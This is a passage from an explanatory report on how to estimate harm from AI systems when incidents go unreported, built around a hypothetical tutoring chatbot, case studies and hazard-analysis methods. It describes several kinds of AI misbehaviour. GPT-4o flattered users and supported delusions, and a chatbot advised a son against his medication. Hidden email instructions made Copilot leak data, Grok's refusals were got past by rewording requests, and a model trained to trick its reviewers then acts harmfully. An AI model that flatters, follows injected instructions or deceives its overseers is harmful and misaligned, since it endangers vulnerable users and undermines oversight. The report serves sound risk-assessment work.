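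Dividing one number by the other does not give a reporting rate, because neither measures harm that ChatGPT caused. OpenAI's figures describe the state users appear to be in. Many of them were probably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have received good advice there. OpenAI acknowledges that the signs are rare enough that a detector wrongly flags some healthy people, and the estimates may change as its methods improve. It estimated that unsatisfactory replies to such users fell 65% after an update, but it did not publish the starting rate needed to work out how many remained.

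The complaints come from Americans, whereas ChatGPT's users live all over the world. Many of the complaints have nothing to do with injury. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), the documents behind its count, one person objects that shared links exposed private conversations. FedScoop also found complaints about crypto services that people had mistaken for the AI company xAI. Neither outlet could verify the allegations. Some of the most disturbing complaints clearly show that the writer was suffering, but not whether ChatGPT caused the suffering, worsened it or merely featured in it.

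A short list of complaints can't rule out a very low rate of harm, which could still affect many people. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT made matters worse for one in 10,000 of the million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, it would harm about 100 people a week. That is more than the number who complained to the FTC about ChatGPT on any subject in a year.

OpenAI's estimate also gives a rough check on the figure of 300 pupils assumed to have said something dangerous to the tutor. That is 0.15% of its users, the same share that OpenAI estimated for suicidal planning in one week. The real number could well be higher, because the tutor's figure covers six months and includes other dangers such as crash diets.

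### Why people stay silent

Some people never learn that an AI system harmed them. Ezell and colleagues describe an exploit in which security testers hid instructions in an email to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The victim of a real attack like this would not have known there was anything to report.

Others know what the system did but don't recognise it as harmful. According to a complaint published by Gizmodo, a user in Washington asked ChatGPT whether they were hallucinating, and for most of an hour it assured them that they were not. The user complained because ChatGPT later took its assurances back, and might not have complained if it had kept agreeing. The tutor's habit of agreeing hides harm in the same way, because a pupil who is told that a crash diet is a good idea feels helped.

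People who do recognise a harm may not know whom to tell. A mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She went to the agency after failing to find a contact number for OpenAI. The FTC uses complaints to choose investigations and spot trends, but doesn't respond to each complaint.

In 2023, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nude images. The girls in the pictures had never used the app. Jiao and colleagues point out that the harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms, set up the system or could seek redress. A company that surveyed only its own customers would miss such victims.

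Gradual harm is probably the hardest to report, because no single event prompts a complaint. A companion chatbot can make a teenager dependent on it over several weeks, even if every reply complies with the company's rules. The parents may notice that their child has become withdrawn but blame school or adolescence.

These obstacles affect some outcomes more than others. If a pupil died after confiding in the tutor, the family would have strong reasons to look for an explanation, and a death is more likely than a period of distress to reach a court or a newspaper. People also seem to report deaths more often, judging by the British drug data. Even so, someone would have to find the conversation on the pupil's phone and realize that it mattered. A reviewer should therefore assume a higher reporting rate for deaths than for distress, but not a rate close to 100%.

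### When publicity inflates the count

Reports can also overstate harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, warns that public attention to AI increases the number of incidents people report, even if the systems haven't become more dangerous. As AI becomes routine, though, journalists may stop covering failures they would once have written about. Other sources have upward biases too. Several users may send a platform notices about the same incident, companies' own figures may include harms they prevented, and a lawsuit contains allegations that a court may reject.

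Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count of reports combines: how readily people report harm, how much they use the system, and how often each use does harm. A rise or fall in reports could come from a change in any of them. For example, reports about a product would triple in a year if its use doubled and each incident became one and a half times as likely to make the news, even if each use was as likely to do harm as before.

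They recommend starting from a precise question that names the people at risk, what exposes them, the harm to count and the period. For the tutoring chatbot, the question might be how many pupils it encourages in a school year, among those who tell it about a dangerous diet. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares the trends. This works even when most cases go unreported, as long as the reporting rate stays about the same. A scandal between the two periods would change that rate. They advise giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of a hundred.

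### Legal duties to report

Lawmakers have begun to require some companies to report incidents. In the European Union's AI Act, a provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it, such as a school.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities, within 2 to 15 days |
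| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Similar events, within 72 hours |

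These duties directly address cases where a company knows about a harm but the authorities don't. Something similar happened with the Canadian skin reactions, which hospitals treated and recorded but seldom reported to the monitoring programme. Mandatory reports could also lead to better evidence about causes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request, which would supply much of what news stories lack.

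A duty to report is much less effective when the company doesn't know about the harm. A Waymo's sensors record a collision, but a company that sells an AI tutor has no sensor to tell it that a pupil has stopped eating. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard. The two American laws are narrower still, and a single pupil's stay in hospital would fall far below their threshold for catastrophic harm. In any case, they would bind the developer of the tutor's underlying model, if it is large enough, and not the small company that sells the tutor.

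Outsiders may not learn much from the reports either. Under the EU's rules, reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for public disclosure in the American laws. A school choosing between two AI tutors would still have to rely on the news to learn about past harm. None of the laws requires the details that Jiao and colleagues want for incidents involving children, such as the child's age band and whether the child had used the system.

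The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform after release. It doesn't specify how to analyze the data, so a provider might do little more than count complaints. But if the tutor were classed as high-risk, this duty could help its 300 most exposed pupils more than the duty to report, because it would give the company a reason to check conversations that nobody has complained about.

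## Cases in which harm followed a clean record, and warnings that did not come true

Some products have hurt people after a period when their makers believed the record was clean, and others have done much less damage than people feared. These cases help the tutor's reviewer because they show what people knew at the time and which check would have found the danger.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

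The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from their injuries. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents, so the main account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on public documents.

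The Therac-25's safety record looked good at first. The Georgia hospital where the first overdose happened had used its machine for about six months before then. A hospital in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from an older model, the Therac-20, which was not known to have overdosed anyone.

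The older Therac-20's safety record depended on its hardware. It had the same programming error as the Therac-25, but when the settings were dangerous, the hardware stopped the beam and a fuse blew. People treated the blown fuses as a nuisance, although each one was a near miss. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied on the software instead.

The Georgia patient said the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether this was possible, and the company said it was not. In July 1985 a second patient received an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch, changed the mechanism, and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In November it learned that the Georgia patient was suing. Two months later, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient with striped burns. AECL's support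 supervisor replied that the machine had not caused the burns and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients".

In March 1986 a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a man. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, found nothing wrong and told the hospital that they knew of no earlier overdoses. The hospital put the machine back into service, and within days it fatally overdosed a second patient.

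Hospitals did tell AECL about injured patients, so under-reporting doesn't explain this failure. The company kept its record clean by rejecting each report, partly on the grounds that there were no others. A reviewer who asks a company how many harms it knows of should also ask how many reports it has dismissed, and why.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis included the scenario that later occurred, in which the computer selected the wrong mode. It appeared in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The company put the scenario's probability at four in a billion, but the analysis left out programming errors, which were what went wrong.

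Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found one cause by working with the machine's operator to repeat what she had typed until the error message reappeared. The fault occurred only when someone corrected a setting within about eight seconds, which took practice. Slow, careful testers would probably never have triggered it, and the danger increased as operators became more skilled. So six months without incident under new operators were poor evidence of how the machine would behave with experienced ones.

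### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly because the people who had tried the update liked it. The update made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had also supported delusions.

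The evidence before release was favourable. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The new version generally did well on the company's standard tests, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

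OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, so this probably weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. A satisfied user is usually at least weak evidence that nothing is wrong, but sycophancy could itself make users more satisfied. The tutor's maker would have the same problem if it cited high ratings from pupils.

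OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who pointed out that OpenAI's own description of how its models should behave had an entire section against it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some were researching emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of the required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Testing whether the model agreed with users who proposed bad ideas would probably have revealed the change.

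Feedback after release exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many could see the flattery and share examples. Sycophancy that appeared only with lonely or deluded users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

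In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify anyone the update injured. The case is strong evidence that favourable ratings can hide a hazard, but weaker evidence of how much harm that hazard did in a few days.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

People can use Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, through an account on the social network X. It had been able to edit pictures there since about April 2025. Its record was not entirely clean, since the technology news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that users were getting Grok to undress women in photographs, but this happened far less often than it did that winter.

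On 23 and 24 December, xAI added a button for editing any image on X. A week later, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

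The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the number of sexualised images in the sample as 12,995, or 65%. Each sampled image represented 230 on X, so CCDH's estimate was about three million sexualised images in total. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

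With 101 such images in the sample, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" matters more than sampling error. CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH didn't look at the users' requests. The three million images therefore include an unknown number of invented people and perhaps some people who had consented. Analyses by Conger and colleagues and in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used different definitions.

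| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Even the lowest estimate is far larger than the complaints would have suggested. X told Canada's privacy commissioner that by 6 March, after reports from Canadian users, it had removed 126 posts for showing child sexual abuse or intimate images shared without consent. That figure covers one country and a narrower class of images, so it can't be used to calculate a reporting rate. But a reviewer who had seen only those posts could not have guessed that Grok had made millions of sexualised images.

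Like AECL, xAI had written the scenario down. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes a risk assessment in which xAI recognised that people could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. The company rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards, and didn't consider what would happen if large numbers of users tried at once. It also didn't separately assess Grok's account on X, because it saw the account as just another way to use existing features. But the account published its pictures automatically, so a stranger's request could humiliate someone in front of everyone who read the thread.

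X made a similar omission in the yearly risk assessments that the European Union requires of large platforms. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item".

Testers could have discovered the danger before the button appeared by asking Grok to undress people in photographs and rewording the request whenever it refused. According to the two companies, users got around the safeguards with innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss". The worst case was also easy to imagine, since the pupils in Almendralejo had done the same thing to their classmates in 2023 with a much less popular app.

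Regulators have reached few final decisions. In June 2026 the Canadian commissioner found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by making the images without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. He noted that they took more than ten days after learning of the problem to introduce technical restrictions. The companies disagreed with his conclusions and said their changes had roughly halved Grok's violations. The commissioner replied that the original number of violations was unknown. The companies promised audits and quarterly reports but refused to suspend the image generator. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* explains that he has no power to fine them or order a suspension.

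Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the investigation as still open and now focused on illegal content. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by early December either, though an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect that week.

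### Dutch parents whom nobody believed

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud over more than a decade and demanded their benefits back. The people harmed complained. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning computer model to help choose whom to investigate. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system.

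A high score only led to a check, and the worst damage came from how strictly officials then applied the law. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could oblige a family to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up.

Parents objected, appealed and went to court. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman had criticised the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's own legal advisers had written that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the courts and parliament as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, when estimates put the number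 of affected parents at about 26,000.

The authority could hardly have said that nobody had complained, but an official who already believed that a parent was a fraudster could see the parent's complaint as an attempt to keep the money. In the tutor's case, a company might similarly dismiss a mother's complaint because her son was troubled before he used the chatbot. Counting complaints more carefully would not solve this, because the same people would still decide which ones to believe.

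An analyst could have used the rules alone to describe a worst case in which the model flags an honest family, an official finds a trivial error, and the family must repay more than it owns. Independent reviewers could have tested whether this was happening by rereading a random sample of files in which parents had objected. To detect the bias, the authority could have checked some applications at random and compared their error rate with that of the applications its model had selected.

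### GPT-2 and the elections of 2024

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It wasn't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

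By then, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it did have evidence that misuse was possible. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

OpenAI's finding is also a clean record, so the same doubts apply to it. It covered nine months, for most of which the full model was not public, and misuse such as fake reviews could have gone unnoticed because nothing would have marked the text as GPT-2's. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Its caution is only a partly convincing explanation for the lack of misuse, because two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019 and no wave of abuse followed. Anyone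 has been able to download the original for seven years, and it has not become associated with any large disinformation campaign.

The warning was therefore probably wrong about GPT-2, though not about language models in general. Bengio and colleagues note that scams using newer systems are well documented. OpenAI had identified a real mechanism of harm several years before models were good enough for it to matter much.

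A second warning concerned elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024*, in which nearly 1,500 surveyed experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The report pointed to AI-generated content and to elections in which close to three billion people would vote. Many commentators made the more specific, testable prediction that AI fakes would disrupt those elections.

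Deepfakes appear to have had little effect on the 2024 elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases that *Wired* had collected from around the world. In half of them, the makers had not intended to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. These sources can miss fakes that spread in private messages, and there were some real attempts to mislead voters, such as a phone call in a cloned voice of President Biden that told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But if fakes had swung a national election, traces would probably have appeared in the polling or in later investigations.

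Both warnings were largely right that AI could produce the material. They were much less reliable about the later steps, in which someone finds the AI version more useful than existing methods, gets it to many people, and changes what those people believe or do. A scenario whose harm depends on persuading an electorate needs evidence for all of these steps. The Grok scenario needed far less evidence, because a sexualised picture can harm the person in it as soon as somebody posts it.

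### Why cases can't give a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism is real. The Therac-25 showed that 500 safe treatments do not rule out a lethal software fault, and the GPT-4o update strongly suggests that good user ratings do not rule out a harmful personality. If the tutor has the same features as a system that failed, such as training on pupils' ratings, the reviewer has good reason to include that mechanism in a scenario.

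Reported cases cannot show how often a clean record misleads. Hardly anyone writes about products that keep working without trouble, and journalists may not have room for all the products that do harm. Suppose that 1,000 AI products each complete six months without a complaint. Readers will know of ten disasters if ten of the products later do serious harm and journalists write about all ten, or if 200 do serious harm and journalists write about only ten. A clean record would mislead 1% of the time in the first situation and 20% in the second.

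The best-known failed warnings are also unrepresentative. GPT-2 is famous partly because OpenAI publicized its caution and was later mocked for it. Most mistaken warnings never attract that much attention, and a warning that leads someone to fix a product may look mistaken afterwards because the harm never happened. Counting famous missed harms and famous false alarms would therefore not show whether reviewers worry too much or too little.

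Hindsight also makes scenarios look more obvious than they were. AECL's fault tree and xAI's risk assessment are good evidence because they predate the harm. It is much easier to say after the Dutch scandal that an analyst could have predicted it. Nobody knows how many equally plausible scenarios the same analyst would have written about things that never happened.

To find a failure rate, researchers have to list the products before they know how each turned out. Downing, Shah and colleagues did this for medicines in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017). They took all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them for a median of almost 12 years. For 71 of them (32%), the agency later issued a serious new safety warning or the manufacturer withdrew the product for safety reasons, though only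 three were withdrawn. The first such event typically came about four years after approval.

The 32% figure doesn't apply to AI tutors, because these medicines had passed clinical trials, which AI tutors rarely do, and because a new warning is much less serious than a disaster. But a school authority could use the same method by listing every AI tutor its schools buy in a given year and examining each one a few years later, including those nobody has complained about.

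## How a worst-case scenario for an AI system is built

AECL and xAI each wrote down a scenario that later happened and hurt people, but dismissed it beforehand as improbable or already under control. Analysts are less likely to repeat this mistake if they decide how bad the harm could be before discussing how likely it is. A group of German public agencies has turned this idea into a short procedure, and engineers have more elaborate methods for finding the hazards that start a scenario.

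### The German guidelines

Under the *Guidelines for the Use of AI in the Administrative Work* of the Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services, officials judging a planned AI system imagine that it makes a wrong decision and describe a plausible worst case of what follows. At this stage, they ignore how likely that outcome is. If mistakes could have very different consequences, they can work through several scenarios. Experts from twenty agencies, which handle matters such as pensions, unemployment benefits and accidents at work, drafted the guidelines with Germany's labour ministry before the European Union adopted its AI Act.

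Officials then ask whom the decision affects, how, and how severely. They consider what kinds of people are affected, how many there are, and whether rights are at stake, such as equal treatment, data privacy or entitlement to a benefit. Severity depends partly on objective facts, such as whether the system decides about €100 or €1,000 and whether a mistake would affect 50 people or 500. It also depends on personal circumstances, because losing a payment is much worse for someone who needs it to live on. Finally, officials consider possible harm to society, such as a loss of trust in official information.

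The network mentions a chatbot that only gives non-binding answers based on a government website as an example of far less serious harm. The tutoring chatbot could do more harm because it can respond to anything a teenager writes, instead of repeating a fixed body of information. A hurried reviewer might overlook this and class the tutor as low-harm too, since its answers don't bind anyone either. The government chatbot also deserves closer review, because a claimant who relies on a wrong deadline could lose a month's income.

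### The criticality matrix

The network plots its answers on a criticality matrix, a chart that the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig devised in 2019. One axis shows the potential for harm. The other shows how much people depend on the system, which officials judge by three things:

- Switchability: can the authority do the work without the system, and can members of the public avoid it?
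- Human oversight: do people with enough time, information and skill check what the system produces?
- Redress: can someone challenge a decision in practice as well as on paper, and what happens to them while they wait?

How much people depend on a system can vary greatly even when its technical task stays the same. Suppose a program checks whether applications for benefits are complete. Applicants depend on it very little if it only warns them while they fill in the form. They depend on it slightly more if they can't submit the form without its approval, and far more if it rejects applications automatically and applying again is difficult.

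An analyst assessing a program that selects cases for officials to examine has to find out how carefully officials review the selected cases and what happens to the cases they never see. The Dutch tax authority's risk model was such a program.

Officials assume the worst case for each answer when they place a system on the matrix. This guards against wishful thinking, but they could combine answers that can't be true together. For example, the poorest claimants might suffer most from a mistake, while the system decides only wealthier claimants' applications without a human check. Writing out a complete scenario exposes such contradictions.

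Krafft, Zweig and König (2020), in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, present a later version of the matrix. In place of dependence, they use the scope a system has to act against the legitimate expectations of the people it affects. They prefer "scope" to probability because nobody may know the exact probability. The scope is larger when people can't switch to another system or judge its results for themselves, when the system is complex enough to learn something unforeseen, and when no human re-examines its decisions. They sort systems into five classes:

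| Class | Example | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A service that picks clothes, which customers can return | Little or no regulation |
| 1 | Advertisements in a search engine | Disclosure of basic information, and tests from outside |
| 2 | Software that selects job applicants | Proof that the system pursues acceptable objectives |
| 3 | Detection of breast cancer in scans | Thorough audits and traceable decisions |
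| 4 | Lethal autonomous weapons, a contested case | Possibly a ban |

Class 1 exists because a negligible harm can become substantial when it happens to many people. Krafft and colleagues intend the boundaries as a guide and give no exact thresholds.

The matrix also affects how officials review systems after launch. The network wants them to reassess any system when it draws complaints, makes errors or is changed. They must also review the most critical systems regularly, even if nothing has prompted a review.

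### Four methods for finding hazards

A wrong decision about a benefit is fairly easy to imagine, but it is much harder to foresee everything that could go wrong with a chatbot that can discuss any subject. Engineers have developed several methods for searching systematically for possible failures.

| Method | Where the analyst starts | What the analyst does next | What the analyst can easily miss |
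|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | A component or a step in a process | Asks how it could fail, why, and with what effect | Harm that happens although every component works as intended |
| Fault tree | An accident | Works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it | Causes that nobody thought to include |
| Event tree | An event that could start an accident | Works forwards, asking whether each safeguard holds | Unlisted starting events, and harm that builds up gradually |
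| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | A loss that people want to prevent | Maps who controls what, and looks for unsafe actions | How likely each hazard is |

In an FMEA of the tutor, one component might be a filter that looks for messages from pupils in danger. It could miss a hint, perhaps because its makers trained it only on explicit statements, and the chatbot would then continue as normal. Touzet and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the component is the process that trains a model on human feedback. It fails by rewarding answers that trick the reviewers, and the model later takes harmful actions on its own. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the probability as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low.

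Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why this multiplication is mathematically flawed. The scores only rank failures, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A grave, infrequent failure with scores of 8, 3 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as a mild, frequent one with 3, 8 and 8. Sorting failures by severity first, without multiplying, is therefore safer in a worst-case analysis.

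A fault tree for the tutor might start with a pupil coming to harm after the chatbot encouraged a dangerous plan. For this to happen, the pupil must mention the plan, the chatbot must support it, and everyone else must fail to step in. Because all three conditions are necessary, the analyst joins them with an "and". The chatbot might support the plan because the filter failed or because an update made the model more agreeable, and the analyst joins these causes with an "or". A fault tree can miss a risk if the analyst leaves out a cause, as AECL did with programming errors.

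An event tree could start with a pupil writing about wanting to die. The analyst asks whether the filter flags the message, whether the chatbot gives a helpline, and whether an adult finds out. Each question has two possible answers, so the tree has eight paths, and all three safeguards fail in only one of them. An event tree works well for a single crisis, but less well for a pupil who gradually becomes dependent on the chatbot, because no particular event starts the process.

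STPA grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, the engineer who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents. It treats safety as a matter of control over the whole system, including the people in it. The analyst works in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the part of the system to study.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls whom, and what information comes back to each controller.
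3. For each control action, ask whether it could be dangerous to take it, to omit it, or to take it at the wrong time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example because a controller misunderstands the situation.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA, unlike FMEA, does not focus on reliability, failures or likelihood. STPA is therefore a good match for the German procedure, which also leaves probability until later.

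Some experimental evidence suggests that STPA finds more than FMEA or fault trees. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA were on average 12% more effective than those who used FMEA and 21% more effective than those who used fault trees, but they also needed 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. The experiment concerned conventional safety-critical software, so the percentages may not hold for AI.

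Companies can use more than one method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists fault trees, STPA and FMEA among the techniques available to the company's engineers. Waymo valued STPA for finding dangerous, non-obvious interactions between components, including some that occur when nothing has broken.

### STPA in three AI projects

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three machine-learning systems. The first was a Dutch model for warning doctors that a premature baby might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second was a Canadian system that learned to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a human approving each dose. The third case covered image generators that artists use to plan videos.

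Some of the hazards lay well outside the models. In the sepsis project, the team preparing the data could accidentally include measurements that reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on that data might do well in tests but be of little use on the ward, because it would be detecting what the doctor already suspected. A doctor who didn't understand why the alarm had gone off could also order the wrong test.

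An insulin pump could fail to release the necessary dose in time, a kind of fault that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) also finds. The harms at stake included loss of comfort and autonomy as well as injury and death. With the image generators, developers could set a safety filter at the wrong level, perhaps because the person responsible for safety requirements had no time to review the data before launch.

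In all three projects, teams often didn't get information from each other. For example, model developers used data that another group had collected, and had no regular way to tell that group about problems. A reviewer of the tutor should look for the same gap, because the small company that sells it relies on a model from a much larger developer.

The researchers checked their findings against published work and with experts, but not against later accidents. The study therefore shows that STPA can identify plausible hazards in AI systems, but not how many it misses. None of the three systems was an AI agent that carries out long tasks on its own. The researchers acknowledge that STPA describes relationships as control and feedback, which leaves out much of how people influence each other. They also acknowledge that a careless analysis could give false reassurance.

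Analysts of learning systems may also need to examine how the model was developed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, an extended version of STPA that covers the development process and the model's separate functions in more detail. The paper reports that ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA did, but that DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer.

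### How much of the system to analyze

In a paper dated March 2023 and released as a preprint in June 2026, Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI, partly because they assume that parts fail at random. The designers of a machine-learning model decide how it learns but not what it learns, so they can't specify its parts as they would a valve. Studying components separately also misses failures of the whole system. And a system can hurt people by doing exactly what its makers intended, without any component failing.

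Khlaaf would instead analyze hazards within a defined domain of use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements rather than "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf describes an AI system's domain by its application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. The analyst goes through these categories and records each hazard with its trigger and effects. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier's training data did not represent all skin tones properly. The trigger is using the classifier on a person who isn't white, and the effect is a greater risk of missing a cancer.

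Others still see a use for FMEA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to include failures in data, models, tools, human organisations and governance. An analyst could then list unclear procedures for passing on warnings as a cause of failure. Broadening what counts as a component in this way answers part of Khlaaf's objection. But it doesn't supply reliable failure rates, and an analyst who examines failures one at a time can still overlook a dangerous combination. For the tutor, FMEA seems useful for checking specific safeguards but not for deciding whether the whole product is low-harm.

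A different approach starts from probabilistic risk assessment, the method Rasmussen's team used for nuclear reactors. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) agree with Khlaaf that diagrams of component failures are not enough for AI. They ask analysts to examine four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its specialised knowledge, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the analyst asks what harm would become possible if that aspect alone reached its highest plausible level. The analyst then traces a path from the system to the harm, working in both directions, and estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands.

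Wisakanto and colleagues also separate harm caused by competence from harm caused by incompetence. An incompetent AI tutor might overlook a hint that a pupil is in danger, while a highly competent one might be so pleasant to talk to that a lonely pupil stops talking to other people. A company that measures only mistakes would miss the second danger.

The two approaches differ most in how widely they search. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth because they consider "a mediocre answer to the right question" more useful than a precise answer to the wrong one. They criticise safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, because their writers may choose a conveniently narrow context that excludes serious risks. Someone who used Khlaaf's method carelessly could make the same mistake. If the tutor's maker defined its domain as "help with schoolwork", the analysis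 would leave out the pupil who confides in it at night.

Khlaaf expects analysts to consider how a system might leave its intended domain. In practice, this means describing how pupils actually use the tutor, including uses the company never wanted, and then searching broadly within that description for worst cases. A narrower domain is justified only if something reliably keeps pupils inside it.

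### The tutoring chatbot from start to finish

The tutor's users are mostly teenagers. They use it on school computers and private phones, at any hour, mainly for schoolwork but sometimes to talk about themselves. A reviewer could begin with these losses and hazards:

| Loss | Hazards that could lead to it |
|---|---|
| A pupil dies or suffers a serious injury | The chatbot supports a dangerous plan, or a pupil in danger tells only the chatbot |
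| A pupil's mental health gets worse | The chatbot encourages dependence or confirms a pupil's despair |
| Other people learn a pupil's secrets | The company stores intimate conversations without enough protection |
| Pupils learn less | The chatbot teaches wrong methods convincingly or does the work for them |
| Schools and parents lose trust in useful teaching software | Any of these hazards, if the company hides the problem |

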